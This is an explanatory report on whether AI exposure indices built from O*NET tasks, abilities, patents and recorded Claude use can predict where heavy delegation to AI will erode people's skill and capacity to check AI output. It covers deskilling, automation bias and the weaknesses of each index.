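# Can AI exposure indices predict where delegation will erode human oversight?

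## What the question asks and the terms it needs

An AI exposure index scores each occupation by how much of its work AI could do or speed up. Researchers build the score from the tasks or abilities the occupation involves, usually taken from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks, skills and working conditions of about 900 occupations. Economists use the indices mainly to study jobs and wages. The same scores might also predict where people will hand so much work to AI that too few of them can still catch its mistakes.

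The software company OneUptime has handed over a great deal of its work to AI. Its 22 engineers ship half a million lines of code a week and read almost none of it, according to the notes to *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), a DevOps Paradox podcast episode with the company's founder, Nawaz Dhandala. In the setup Dhandala describes, when a service breaks at night, an AI agent (a program that carries out many steps by itself) investigates and writes a fix before waking an engineer, who reviews the fix and merges it. Dhandala would not have trusted an agent with this six months earlier.

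Sometimes the engineer will have to do the whole job. *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (Palcuie, 2026), a talk by a reliability engineer at Anthropic, rated the company's model Claude as superhuman at reading logs but weak at telling cause from correlation when it looks for the root of a failure. The agent may also be down itself. On 3 September 2026, Claude, ChatGPT and Grok had overlapping outages, which also hit the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that the first ChatGPT fault lasted about half an hour and some of the Grok failures three and a half hours, with no confirmed common cause. Outages are common, but *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) noted that it is unusual for all three to fail at once. A team whose fallback is a rival company's model still has to plan for both models failing together.

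Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, imagine an organization in which an automated service does much of the detailed checking of software changes. Reviews get faster, and staff get less practice at checking. If the service fails, or the software changes in ways the service can't check, company policy is for experienced staff to review the changes instead. Gan and Gan ask what evidence, beyond a name on the duty roster, shows that those staff can still recognize the errors and that their ability will last until help arrives.

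### Exposure, delegation and oversight capacity

Exposure is a property of tasks. A capability-based index counts a task as exposed if AI could do it, whether or not anybody uses AI for it. An index of observed exposure also draws on records of people using an AI system for the task. People delegate when they let an AI system perform a task that a person used to perform, and at most review the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation more broadly, to include the transfer of authority and accountability. The narrow sense is enough for discussing the loss of skill, which depends on who gets the practice.

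Heavy use of AI can involve little full delegation. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, they reported using Claude in about 60 percent of their work, yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20 percent. These shares reflect the models available that summer and have probably changed considerably since.

Checking skill is a person's ability to detect a specified kind of error without the AI's help. The kind of error has to be specified because an engineer who always spots memory leaks may be very poor at spotting security holes. A measure of checking skill should also count false alarms, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error without being able to tell good work from bad.

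Oversight capacity is the number and skill of the people who can check AI output, relative to the amount there is to check. It can therefore shrink even if no one loses skill. Gan (2026) gives the arithmetic in *Execution and Evaluation*. If software can check a fifth of all outputs mechanically and the staff have time for half of the rest, then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 percent, get checked. If AI doubles the volume and the staff stay the same, the share drops to 40 percent. Tomašev and colleagues say organizations need to establish how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptable error rate. They expect the answer to differ by field and by how critical the work is.

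### Bainbridge's argument

The worry about skill is much older than generative AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how designers of process plants and flight decks automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

Taking over requires the skill to control the process and the knowledge to diagnose what is wrong, and both fade with disuse. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with few actions, while a beginner makes it oscillate around the target. Bainbridge argued that after a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may be a beginner again. People quickly retrieve knowledge they use often, and working knowledge of a plant develops only through use and feedback, so classroom teaching without practical exercises is no substitute. Takeover also demands more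 skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

The irony in the title is that the most successful automated systems, which people rarely need to touch, may need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators who now monitored them, and that the next generation of operators could not be expected to have those skills.

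The paper is five pages of reasoning supported by a handful of operator studies, and it does not measure a workforce before and after automation. Bainbridge wrote that where stopping a process is simple and cheap, the straightforward design stops it automatically, so nobody has to take over. The argument applies fully to processes that are hard to stop, such as an aircraft in flight or a service that customers depend on around the clock.

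In *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, Kalache (2026) argues that on-call engineers safely learn how their systems fail by handling routine incidents, which AI now handles instead. Kalache predicts that average repair times will fall while complex incidents take far longer to resolve. The prediction is testable, but Kalache offers no data and works for Rootly, a company that has helped build incident simulations to address this problem.

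### Three failures that look alike

Suppose the fix that arrives at 3 a.m. contains a bug, and the engineer approves it. Several quite different things may have gone wrong.

She may miss such a bug because of lost skill, meaning that she would have caught it two years ago but would not now, even with the AI switched off and an hour to spare.

Or she could have seen the error but went along because the agent had marked the fix as safe. Psychologists call this automation bias: people follow an automated aid's wrong advice, or miss what it fails to flag, even when they have the skill to see the error. Gan and Gan cite research that found this bias in experts too, and found that training and instructions had not prevented it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a related habit among users of agents, "approval fatigue", in which people who face a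 stream of permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Or she has the skill and is willing to disagree with the agent, but she was asleep while it worked, so she does not know what it has already tried or what changed in the last hour. Human-factors researchers call this a loss of situation awareness. Bainbridge called the operator's running picture of the process "working storage" and observed that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it up. InfoQ (2026), reporting the views of Uptime Labs, Rootly's partner in those simulations, lists fading skill and missing context as separate risks of automated incident response.

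All of these leave the same record, a bad fix that a human approved, so telling them apart takes a test. If the engineer misses the bug on fresh cases, with the AI off and the background supplied, she lacks the skill. If she catches it there but misses it when shown a wrong recommendation, the problem is automation bias. If half an hour with the logs restores her performance, she lacked context. The remedies differ, because more practice does little for a reviewer who defers to the AI, and a better handover doesn't help one who has forgotten how to diagnose a fault.

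Automation bias and missing context can appear in the first week after a team adopts an AI system, but skill takes longer to fade, so a jump in missed errors right after adoption is poor evidence of lost skill.

### Two meanings of "deskilling"

"Deskilling" can mean that a job has come to require less skill or that a person has lost skill. Bainbridge used it in the first sense, for operators whose work had been reduced to monitoring and who insisted on high pay as the last symbol of a status the job no longer justified. A master typesetter who now minds a machine has a deskilled job but keeps their own skill for a while. The engineer on call may be losing skill even though her job demands as much as ever, perhaps more, since only the hard incidents reach her.

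In this report, deskilling means that a person loses a skill they once had through lack of practice. The definition concerns the person rather than the job because missed errors depend on the person. Measuring deskilling therefore requires a test of unaided performance, meaning how well people do the task with the AI switched off, since wages and job advertisements are evidence only about the job. Learners who never gained a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it are a separate case, failure to acquire skill. A before-and-after test will not reveal this failure because the learner's score was never higher.

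Some of the engineers Anthropic interviewed were relaxed about losing coding skills. One admitted it was happening but thought the skills "could come back if they ever needed to". Another said that worrying about rusty skills assumes coding will some day return to what it was before AI, and that it won't. This seems a fair point about writing code but a weaker one about checking it, because supervising Claude requires the same skills that people lose by relying on it. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision".

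### From score to missed error

For an exposure score to give warning of missed errors, a chain of five links has to hold:

1. A task scores as exposed.
2. Employers or workers adopt AI and delegate the task to it.
3. The people who used to do the task stop practising it.
4. Their checking skill falls, or newcomers never form it.
5. More errors get past them.

A capability-based index measures only the first link. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), for example, presents an index in which a language model splits each task into two to five subtasks and labels each one from E0 to E3 by what AI can technically do. The subtasks that take most of the worker's time determine the whole task's label. A two-minute check at the end would barely affect that label, even though it may be the only step that keeps a bad output from reaching a customer. An index of observed exposure partly measures the second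 link, but it records use, which is not necessarily delegation.

Exposure indices could still predict where oversight will erode. The number of cigarettes people smoke predicts lung cancer without anyone examining their lungs, because the steps in between are dependable enough. Whether exposure predicts missed errors depends on whether the four steps between them are dependable too. If each step held in 70 percent of cases, independently of the others, only about 24 percent (0.7⁴) of exposed tasks would end in more missed errors. The 70 percent figure is invented, but a chain of four moderately reliable steps is unreliable.

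There are reasons to doubt each step. Employers may leave a capable AI unused because of cost or liability. Workers may keep practising, as some of Anthropic's engineers do when they occasionally solve by hand a problem they know Claude could handle. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) say it is an open question whether lost practice leads to lost skill with generative AI. They contrast a contested colonoscopy study with meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. At the last step, an AI that makes fewer mistakes can reduce total errors even as people get worse at finding them, so their weakness shows only when the AI fails.

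Another problem with observed exposure is that high scores could mark the safer tasks, which would reverse the prediction. Anthropic's engineers said they tend to delegate work they can easily verify. If people elsewhere do the same, recorded AI use will be heaviest where errors are easiest to catch. That pattern may not last, since the share of Anthropic's Claude Code sessions that involved design or planning, which engineers said they mostly kept for themselves, rose from 1 to nearly 10 percent between February and August 2025.

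### What an advance warning would be for

Waiting for errors to appear is a poor alternative, because skill takes time to rebuild. Gan and Gan give an example in which a team needs a checking skill of 1, keeps 90 percent of its skill per period without practice, and must wait four periods before new training has any effect. If its skill starts at 1, it falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 during the wait. To stay at 1 or above, it has to start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.37. In general, the starting skill must be the required skill times q^−(L−1), where q is the share that survives each period and L is the lag. With a lag of ten periods, the same team would need to start at about 2.58. The engineer who expects to get the skills back when needed is assuming a very short lag. The numbers are illustrative, and the requirement is smaller if checking by hand during the outage itself restores skill.

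The supply of experts reacts even more slowly. In Gan's model, if firms hire fewer beginners today, the number of senior people able to judge the work stays the same until that smaller cohort reaches seniority, then falls, so headcounts would look healthy for years. Gan describes this prediction as untested.

An employer with a usable warning could decide, before the skill is lost, which tasks staff should keep doing by hand and how many people to keep in practice. Trainers could build exercises for newcomers to replace the routine work that AI is about to take over. Regulators, who already write duties of human oversight into law, could ask for proof that workers in the occupations most at risk can perform without AI. These measures cost money or reduce output, since work done by hand is slower, so false alarms also do harm. A useful score therefore has to separate the exposed occupations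 whose workers will lose the ability to check AI's work from those whose workers will keep it.

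## How an exposure index is built

Whether an exposure score can make that separation depends on what goes into it. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, built the index that much later research reuses or adapts. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They wanted to know how much American work a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could speed up. They collected a label for each task that O\*NET lists for an occupation, converted the labels into numbers and averaged them within each occupation.

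### Labelling the tasks

"GPTs are GPTs" used a version of O\*NET that lists 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. Each task is a short statement, such as "Monitor system operation to detect potential problems" for computer systems engineers. O\*NET also links many tasks to 2,087 broader activities that recur across occupations. Labelling activities instead of tasks saves effort but loses detail. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes checks in person and an online merchant who confirms orders by email. Human raters labelled all the activities and some of the tasks, while an early version of OpenAI's model GPT-4 labelled every task together with its occupation.

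Raters had to imagine a worker of average expertise with access to an LLM, and judge whether it could cut the time for the task by at least half at equal quality. They chose among four labels, shown here with examples from the rubric:

| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | An LLM cannot halve the time at equal quality | Repairing products that failed an inspection |
| E1 | An LLM alone, through a chat window, can halve the time | Translating a text |
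| E2 | An LLM alone cannot, but software built on top of it could | Searching an organization's own records |
| E3 | An LLM plus a system that reads and creates images would save significant time | Reading text from PDFs |

Eloundou and colleagues merge E3 into E2 in all their analyses. They call the 50 percent threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and set it high because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates. In their trial labelling, a task met the threshold roughly when an LLM, or software built on one, could do its core or nearly all of it.

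The label also depends on which AI the raters have in mind. The 2023 rubric describes a model that takes in at most 2,000 words and has no information about the past year unless the user supplies it, so summarizing a long report counted as E2. The 2026 rubric in *Who Counts as Exposed?* describes an agent that browses the web and works in ordinary office software through the worker's login. Under that rubric, only tasks that need custom software or deeper access to company systems get an E2, so summarizing a long report should now get an E1. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) complain in *AI Exposure Scores* that policy studies keep using the 2023 scores without the limits that Eloundou and colleagues attached to them.

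Output counts as "equal quality" if the person who receives it "would not notice or care about LLM assistance". This rule is sensible for raters who must get through thousands of tasks, but a code fix with a hidden bug can satisfy it for months.

The rubric counts checking time only as part of a task's total time. Suppose a repair takes the on-call engineer 60 minutes by hand. If AI drafts it in 5 minutes and she spends 20 minutes checking the draft, the task takes 25 minutes and is labeled E1. It gets the same label if she approves the draft after a glance, as long as nobody notices a drop in quality. The label doesn't depend on her skill either, because the rater assumes average expertise throughout. If a whole profession slowly lost its checking skill, the rubric would give raters no reason to change a label.

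The rubric mentions human judgement in places. One example is an allergist prescribing medication. The rubric's explanation is that the model can guess at diagnoses and write the prescription, but a human still has to make the final decision. The task gets an E2, as would a task that software could finish without human review, if that software took extra work to build. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that both the human raters and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating tasks where a regulation or norm calls for human oversight. These tasks matter most for oversight capacity, and the rubric has no separate label for them.

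### From labels to an occupation's score

The next step turns each label into a number. A task scores 0 for E0, 1 for E1 and *d* for E2 or E3, where *d* is usually 0.5. The occupation's score is then a weighted average:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here *s* is a task's score and *w* is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The value *d* is the credit given to a speed-up that needs software that may not exist yet. Eloundou and colleagues chose 0.5 as their main value because such software requires extra investment, and they also report results for 0 and 1.

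Take an invented version of the on-call engineer's job with four tasks, weighted by time:

| Task | Share of time | Label | *d* = 0 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write fixes | 0.4 | E1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Trace faults through internal systems | 0.3 | E2 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Replace failed hardware | 0.2 | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check fixes against internal records | 0.1 | E2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
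| **Occupation's score** | 1.0 | | **0.40** | **0.60** | **0.80** |

The same job scores 0.40, 0.60 or 0.80 depending on *d*. Evidence about AI cannot determine the right value of *d*, and the value chosen can change which workers count as exposed.

Checking contributes only 0.05 of the middle score. If an LLM could do the check without extra software, its label would rise to E1 and the job's score to 0.65. If AI could not help with the check at all, the label would fall to E0 and the score to 0.55. These scores differ by only a tenth of a point, but the two jobs are very different for oversight. In the first, the engineer can hand over the check along with the fix, while in the second she has to keep checking by hand.

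The score also depends on the weights. Eloundou and colleagues gave tasks that O\*NET marks as "core" twice the weight of those it marks as "supplemental", instead of using time shares. If the first three tasks in the example are core and the check is supplemental, the weights are 2/7, 2/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the score at *d* = 0.5 falls from 0.60 to 0.50. They admit that ignoring a task's relative importance leads to some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers, although a rerun with O\*NET's importance ratings changed little overall. *Who Counts as Exposed?* uses time shares estimated from O\*NET's survey questions about each task's relevance and frequency. Time is a reasonable weight for studying labour costs, but it undervalues short checks.

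Averaging also hides the pattern inside a job. An occupation scores 0.50 if all its tasks are E2, or if workers spend half their time on E1 tasks and half on E0 tasks. In the second case, workers still do half their job by hand however much they use AI. An occupation's score is also the same at every employer, so an engineer at OneUptime, where hardly anybody reads the code, gets the same score as one who writes every line. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) criticizes most existing indices for treating an occupation as a uniform bundle of tasks.

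Task lists may leave out some work. Eloundou and colleagues say it is unclear whether the lists omit skills that are "tacitly required for competent performance of a job", and that their analysis would largely fail if tasks describe work poorly. Lund and colleagues argue that a list of tasks misses judgement, trust and whatever connects one task to the next. Checking seems especially likely to be left out, because people do much of it while doing something else. For example, an engineer writing a fix might notice that yesterday's backup never ran, but the task list need not mention this kind of checking.

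With *d* at 0.5, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80 percent of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent were in occupations with more than half exposed. A high score means that AI, alone or with extra software, could at least halve the time that many of the occupation's tasks take. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately did not distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. If an engineering occupation scores 0.60, the same engineers could end up doing more repairs, an agent could do the repairs and the engineers approve them, or there could be half as many engineers.

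The score also leaves out how the people who check the work learned to do it, although O\*NET holds some related information. It sorts occupations into five "Job Zones" by the education, experience and training they require, from about three months of preparation to four years or more. Eloundou and colleagues found that no workers in the lowest zone were in occupations with more than half of their tasks exposed, compared with 34.5 percent in the fourth zone and 26.5 percent in the fifth. Exposure is therefore concentrated in jobs that take years to learn, where lost skill would be slow to replace. But a Job Zone measures only the amount of preparation, not whether people learn the job by doing the tasks that AI could take over.

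### Abilities and patents

Felten, Raj and Seamans start from the abilities an occupation uses, such as memorization or written comprehension, rather than its tasks. O\*NET records these abilities too. *Artificial Intelligence and Employment*, an OECD study that extends their index to 23 countries, defines it as the degree to which occupations rely on the abilities where AI has made the most progress. Roughly, the calculation multiplies AI's progress in each ability by the occupation's reliance on it and adds up the results. *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages* (Lewandowski, Madoń and Park, 2025) adapts the index to survey data on individual workers and extends it to 108 countries with further surveys and statistical predictions. Two people with the same job title can then have different exposure because they do different things at work, which partly addresses the uniform-bundle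 problem.

A high score on an ability index means that an occupation depends on things AI has been getting better at, but not that AI can do any particular task in that occupation from start to finish. The index is also hard to use for studying oversight. An engineer uses much the same reading and reasoning to write a fix as to check one, so ability scores don't easily distinguish a job in which AI writes and people check from a job in which AI does both. An advantage of the index is that it can reflect progress in an ability before anyone has worked out which tasks the progress will affect.

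The economist Michael Webb compared the text of patents with the text of job tasks. An occupation scores high when its tasks resemble what inventors have described in AI patents. Webb also produced separate scores for software and robots. Patents show what people are trying to build, so they may give earlier notice than records of use. But a high score doesn't show whether the invention works, whether any employer has bought it, or how an employer uses it. A patent for a system that finds tumours on X-rays would resemble the radiologist's task whether the system takes practice away from the radiologist by replacing the first reading or leaves that practice in place by giving a second opinion afterwards.

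### The OECD's capability gap

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, published a newer kind of ability index in *The OECD AI Exposure Measure* (2026). It compares the capabilities each occupation needs with those AI has, and calls AI's shortfall the AI Capability Gap, so a small gap means high exposure. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the comparison covers nine domains. Three concern the physical world: seeing, handling objects and robotic intelligence. The other six are creativity, language, solving problems, dealing with people, critical thinking (including metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking), and memory (with learning and knowledge). Each domain has a five-level scale whose top level is full human equivalence, and in 2025 the OECD placed AI systems between levels 2 and 3.

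OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* (2025) sets out a plan for matching these scales to jobs. Experts on a sample of jobs would judge the level that each occupation or task requires, AI tools and statistical methods would extend those judgements to the rest of O\*NET, and researchers would then subtract AI's current level from the required one. For example, the plan tentatively rates a teacher's task of adapting lessons to different students' needs at level 5 for language and social interaction and level 4 for problem-solving. An AI at level 3 in all three domains would fall two levels short in language and social interaction and one level short in problem-solving.

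Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports an overall gap of 0.8 for office and administrative occupations, with bookkeeping clerks and data entry keyers at or near zero. Legal occupations and teaching both have a gap of 5.8, and community and social service occupations have the largest, 6.4. If AI's cognitive capabilities rose by one level, high exposure would spread to computing, finance and parts of management. The values therefore need frequent updating, which the OECD designed the measure to allow.

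The gap is more relevant to oversight than the other capability-based indices because it includes a separate scale for critical thinking. Someone asking whether AI could take over checking as well as production could start with that scale. The overall gap is less useful here, since it might be the same for two occupations even if AI falls short in critical thinking for one and in handling objects for the other.

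Even a gap of zero does little to predict what happens next, and the OECD says the measure does not forecast automation or job losses. A firm with ten bookkeepers might keep them all, or keep one to review an AI system's output. That bookkeeper would have learned the trade by keeping books, much as the operators in Bainbridge's automated plants had learned theirs by running the plant manually. The index contains no information about where her successor would learn it. The OECD's plan has the same omission for jobs where AI has only some of the required capabilities. The OECD expects people with complementary abilities to work alongside AI in those jobs, but whoever supplies the missing ability may get little practice in the rest of the job.

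### Observed exposure

All the indices so far would give the same score to an occupation in which nobody had ever used AI. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, tried to bring the measure closer to real use by adding records of what people do with Claude. Their observed exposure for a single task is a product of three terms:

observed exposure = minimum-use gate × feasibility filter × automation factor

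The gate is 1 if at least 100 recorded uses at work (about 0.0025 percent of the traffic) match the task, and 0 otherwise. This threshold protects users' privacy and removes tasks with too few records to be reliable. The traffic is from August and November 2025 and includes conversations in the Claude app and requests that programs send directly to the model.

The filter is 1 if the task's Eloundou score is at least 0.5, meaning any label except E0, and 0 otherwise. A task rated beyond an LLM's reach in 2023 therefore gets an observed exposure of zero, no matter how often people now use Claude for it. The filter removed little, because only 3 percent of Claude's recorded use was for such tasks. That share could grow as newer models take on work that looked infeasible in 2023.

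The automation factor ranges from 0.5 to 1. Automated use, where Claude carries out the task for the user, gets full weight, and augmentative use, where the user and Claude work on it together, gets half. If the factor is a simple average of these weights, a task with 60 percent automated use has a factor of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Massenkoff and McCrory then average across the tasks in each occupation, weighting each task by Claude's estimate of the time workers spend on it.

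Suppose the invented engineer's task of writing fixes passes the gate and has a factor of 0.8. Fault tracing fails the gate because engineers mostly use another company's product for it, and hardware replacement fails the filter. The task of checking fixes passes both, but people do it only together with Claude, so its factor is 0.5. The occupation's observed exposure is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.37, compared with 0.60 on the Eloundou index.

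Measured use also falls well below what the capability scores would suggest. Massenkoff and McCrory estimated that LLMs could theoretically do 94 percent of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but found that Claude covered 33 percent. Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives, while 30 percent of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, were in occupations with no coverage. Massenkoff and McCrory list legal constraints and human verification steps among the reasons why use may lag behind capability. For example, authorizing pharmacies' drug refills has the highest Eloundou score, but they had not seen anybody use Claude to do it. If a required human check keeps AI out, a low score would be a sign that oversight is working. *Who Counts as Exposed?* adds that lawyers may look less exposed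 than they are because they rely on specialized legal services that Claude's records don't cover.

*Who Counts as Exposed?* also combines the two approaches. Seven openly available language models label each task, and a statistical procedure finds the mix of their scores that comes closest to observed exposure. Because 92 percent of the tasks have an observed exposure of zero, the model that gives the lowest scores receives just over half of the total weight. The researchers therefore also publish a version without this adjustment, which they recommend for describing what AI can do rather than where people have adopted it.

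The automation factor comes closest of any part of these indices to measuring delegation, but occupations that delegate differently can get the same score. An occupation scores 0.30 if its workers spend 60 percent of their time on tasks they do together with Claude. It also scores 0.30 if they have completely handed over tasks that took 30 percent of their time and do the rest by hand. The first group may still practise every part of the job, while the second has stopped practising nearly a third of it. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that how much more automated use should count is a judgement call, and they found that occupations kept almost the same order under many different choices. That stability is reassuring for a study of employment, but it also means the final ranking carries little separate information about delegation.

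High observed exposure means that people used Claude for a substantial part of an occupation's work, and the measure gives extra weight to the work they had Claude carry out for them. The record can be the same whether a user reads each automated answer carefully or forwards it unread, since the reading may happen in another window or later. An occupation's coverage figure also combines users at every career stage. A senior engineer who has Claude write a routine fix already knows how to write one, while a beginner who makes the same request may never learn. *AI and jobs*, a review of the field by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), notes that exposure measures overlook whether exposure erodes or increases expertise, and lists this among the open research gaps.

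## Whether the indices agree with each other and with recorded AI use

Researchers defend an exposure score by showing that different raters give the same tasks the same labels, that the score ranks jobs much as other indices do, or that people use AI more where the score is high. None of these checks measures how many errors people miss. But a score that failed them would be unlikely to predict later outcomes such as weaker oversight, and the results also show which uses of a score are reasonable.

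### Agreement between raters

Language models now do most of the rating, so the choice of model matters. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the Eloundou rubric and identical tasks to three newer models. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between raters fell as low as 57 percent. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that GPT-4 rated economists as 10 percent exposed, GPT-5 as just over 50 percent, and Claude as 80 percent.

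A larger comparison found that models agree better on the order of jobs than on the amount of exposure. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, had nine models rate 44 work activities in each of 25 British occupation groups. They then weighted the ratings by how important workers said each activity was in their own job. Depending on the model, the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ran from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent. The models' rankings of the activities were much closer, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. (A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.)

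The threshold for exposure, which Henseke and colleagues set at a time saving of 25 percent, has a similar effect. When they raised it to 50 percent for one model, the share of jobs with exposure scores above 0.5 fell from 29 to 4 percent, but the ranking changed little. Running the same model twice also barely changed the ranking, but switching between versions of Google's model changed it about as much as switching to another company's model.

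Averaging over several models helps, up to a point. Henseke and colleagues treat each rating as a sum:

rating = true exposure + error shared by all models + the model's own bias + noise

Averaging shrinks the last two terms, and by their estimate it raises reliability from 0.75 for one model to 0.96 for nine. It does not reduce the shared error. If all nine models were trained on the same mistaken articles about which jobs AI will change, they will all make the same mistake.

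A regulator could use such a ranking to decide which occupations to inspect first. A rule that applied to every occupation above 0.5 would be much harder to defend, because the choice of rating model would determine whether it covered almost no jobs or more than a third of them. Even the ranking may be weak for some occupations that matter for oversight. Lund and colleagues point out that the models Yin and colleagues tested disagreed most about supervisory roles and about occupations that combine mental and physical work.

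### Who counts as exposed

The number of exposed workers also depends on *d*, the credit for a speed-up that needs extra software. The MIT paper *Who Counts as Exposed?* used its seven models to rate all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O\*NET, once without context and once with it. The context was recent news and research passages, facts about working conditions, and the instructions to split each task into parts.

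The table gives the number of American workers, in millions, in occupations that score above 0.5. Both MIT columns use the context.

| *d* | 2023 scores | MIT index, plain average | MIT index, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Raising *d* from 0 to 1 multiplies the 2023 count by more than 13, because GPT-4 put 41 percent of tasks in the classes that *d* affects. The newer models put only 12 to 24 percent of tasks in those classes, so whether the fitted index counts more or fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores depends on *d*. The value of *d* also affects how closely the two indices agree on the ranking of occupations. Their rank correlation is 0.92 at *d* = 0.5 but 0.54 at *d* = 0.

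For a single employer, the right value of *d* depends partly on how much of the extra software it already has. A value near 1 makes sense for OneUptime, where an agent already investigates faults and writes the fixes. A value closer to 0 suits a firm that hasn't connected AI to anything, but a national index has to use the same number for both.

### Agreement between indices

Different indices can rank very different jobs as the most exposed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared seven indices and listed the five most exposed occupations on each. Only data entry keyers appear on more than one list, and they appear on two. Concierges top one list, genetic counselors another and cardiovascular technologists a third.

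The review also correlated each index with wages. The correlation is −0.56 for Frey and Osborne's 2017 index, which extends experts' judgements about whether machines could take over whole occupations, and 0.54 for the ability index by Felten, Raj and Seamans. This comparison is only indirect, because two indices can both give well-paid jobs higher scores and still differ on which of those jobs score highest.

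Henseke and colleagues compared their index with the others. Its rank correlation is −0.58 with Frey and Osborne's index, −0.47 with Webb's robot score and 0.31 with Webb's AI score. The correlation is between 0.75 and 0.80 with recent generative AI indices and with Felten's ability index. It is 0.76 with the human-rated version of the Eloundou scores and 0.75 with the GPT-4 version, so the agreement doesn't seem to come from machines giving similar ratings.

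Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, found a similar split with a different method. Schaal had three models rate tasks on traits expected to affect how easily they can be automated in the long run, such as how much digital training data exists and how much the work depends on knowledge that people can't put into words. The resulting index correlates at 0.72 with the Eloundou scores, despite a completely different prompt. Schaal reports negative relationships with several indices from before language models, including Felten's, which conflicts with the strong positive correlation in the British data. This may be because Schaal's regression includes all the older indices and the Eloundou scores at once. An index can then get a negative coefficient even if its simple correlation is positive, because the Eloundou scores already account for the variation they share.

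Robots and language models affect different work, so a negative correlation with a robot index is not a flaw in a language model index. But it matters for planning, because someone who had used Frey and Osborne's index to decide where to protect workers' skill at checking would have tended to pick the occupations that recent indices rank low.

Indices that agree closely overall can still differ widely on particular jobs. Court reporters' score falls from 0.96 in the 2023 scores to 0.21 in the fitted MIT index. General pediatricians fall from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86. The rubric, the models and the prompt all changed between the two, so these differences can't be attributed to progress in AI alone.

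### Agreement with recorded use

The MIT team tested whether its scores rank tasks with recorded Claude use above tasks without it. It set aside 3,391 tasks that had played no part in fitting the weights, of which 257 had an observed exposure above zero. If one task with recorded use and one without are drawn at random, the 2023 score ranks the used task higher 77 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The four versions of the MIT index do so 79 to 82 percent of the time, and random ranking would do so 50 percent of the time.

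Much of this success comes from Massenkoff and McCrory's filter, which gave a zero to the 1,528 test tasks labeled E0 in 2023, so no task with that label could count as used. Separating the E0 tasks from the rest, and guessing about the rest, would succeed 74 percent of the time. Among the other 1,863 tasks, the 2023 score succeeded only 54 percent of the time, while the MIT versions succeeded 64 to 67 percent of the time.

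Separating E0 tasks from the rest is still informative, because people seldom used Claude for E0 tasks. But among tasks that AI could plausibly speed up, the 2023 score barely predicts which ones people used Claude for. An index must make that distinction to be useful for warning about oversight, because most of the occupations being compared will be exposed.

The context mainly lowered the scores and did little to improve the ranking of tasks. It did help for occupations, where the version with both context and fitted weights had the highest correlation with observed exposure, 0.69, compared with 0.64 for the 2023 index. A correlation of 0.69 accounts for a little under half of the variation between occupations, and the filter affects this comparison too.

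Evidence from other sources supports the broad pattern. Schaal cites research on Microsoft's Bing Copilot in which use correlated with the Eloundou index at above 0.7. The MIT team compared its scores with that research's classification of tasks as physical or non-physical. All four versions of the team's scores separated the two groups better than the 2023 scores did.

### What a zero can mean

Only 7.6 percent of the tasks that the MIT team could match to Claude's records have an observed exposure above zero. A zero can mean that nobody uses AI for the task, but it can also mean that people use another company's product, that adoption has been slow, that the task is too rare to reach 100 recorded uses, or that the 2023 label excluded it.

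A low score based on Claude's records could wrongly suggest that human oversight is not eroding. If a hospital bought a specialized system to read its scans, those records would not include that use, even if the hospital's radiologists were quickly losing practice.

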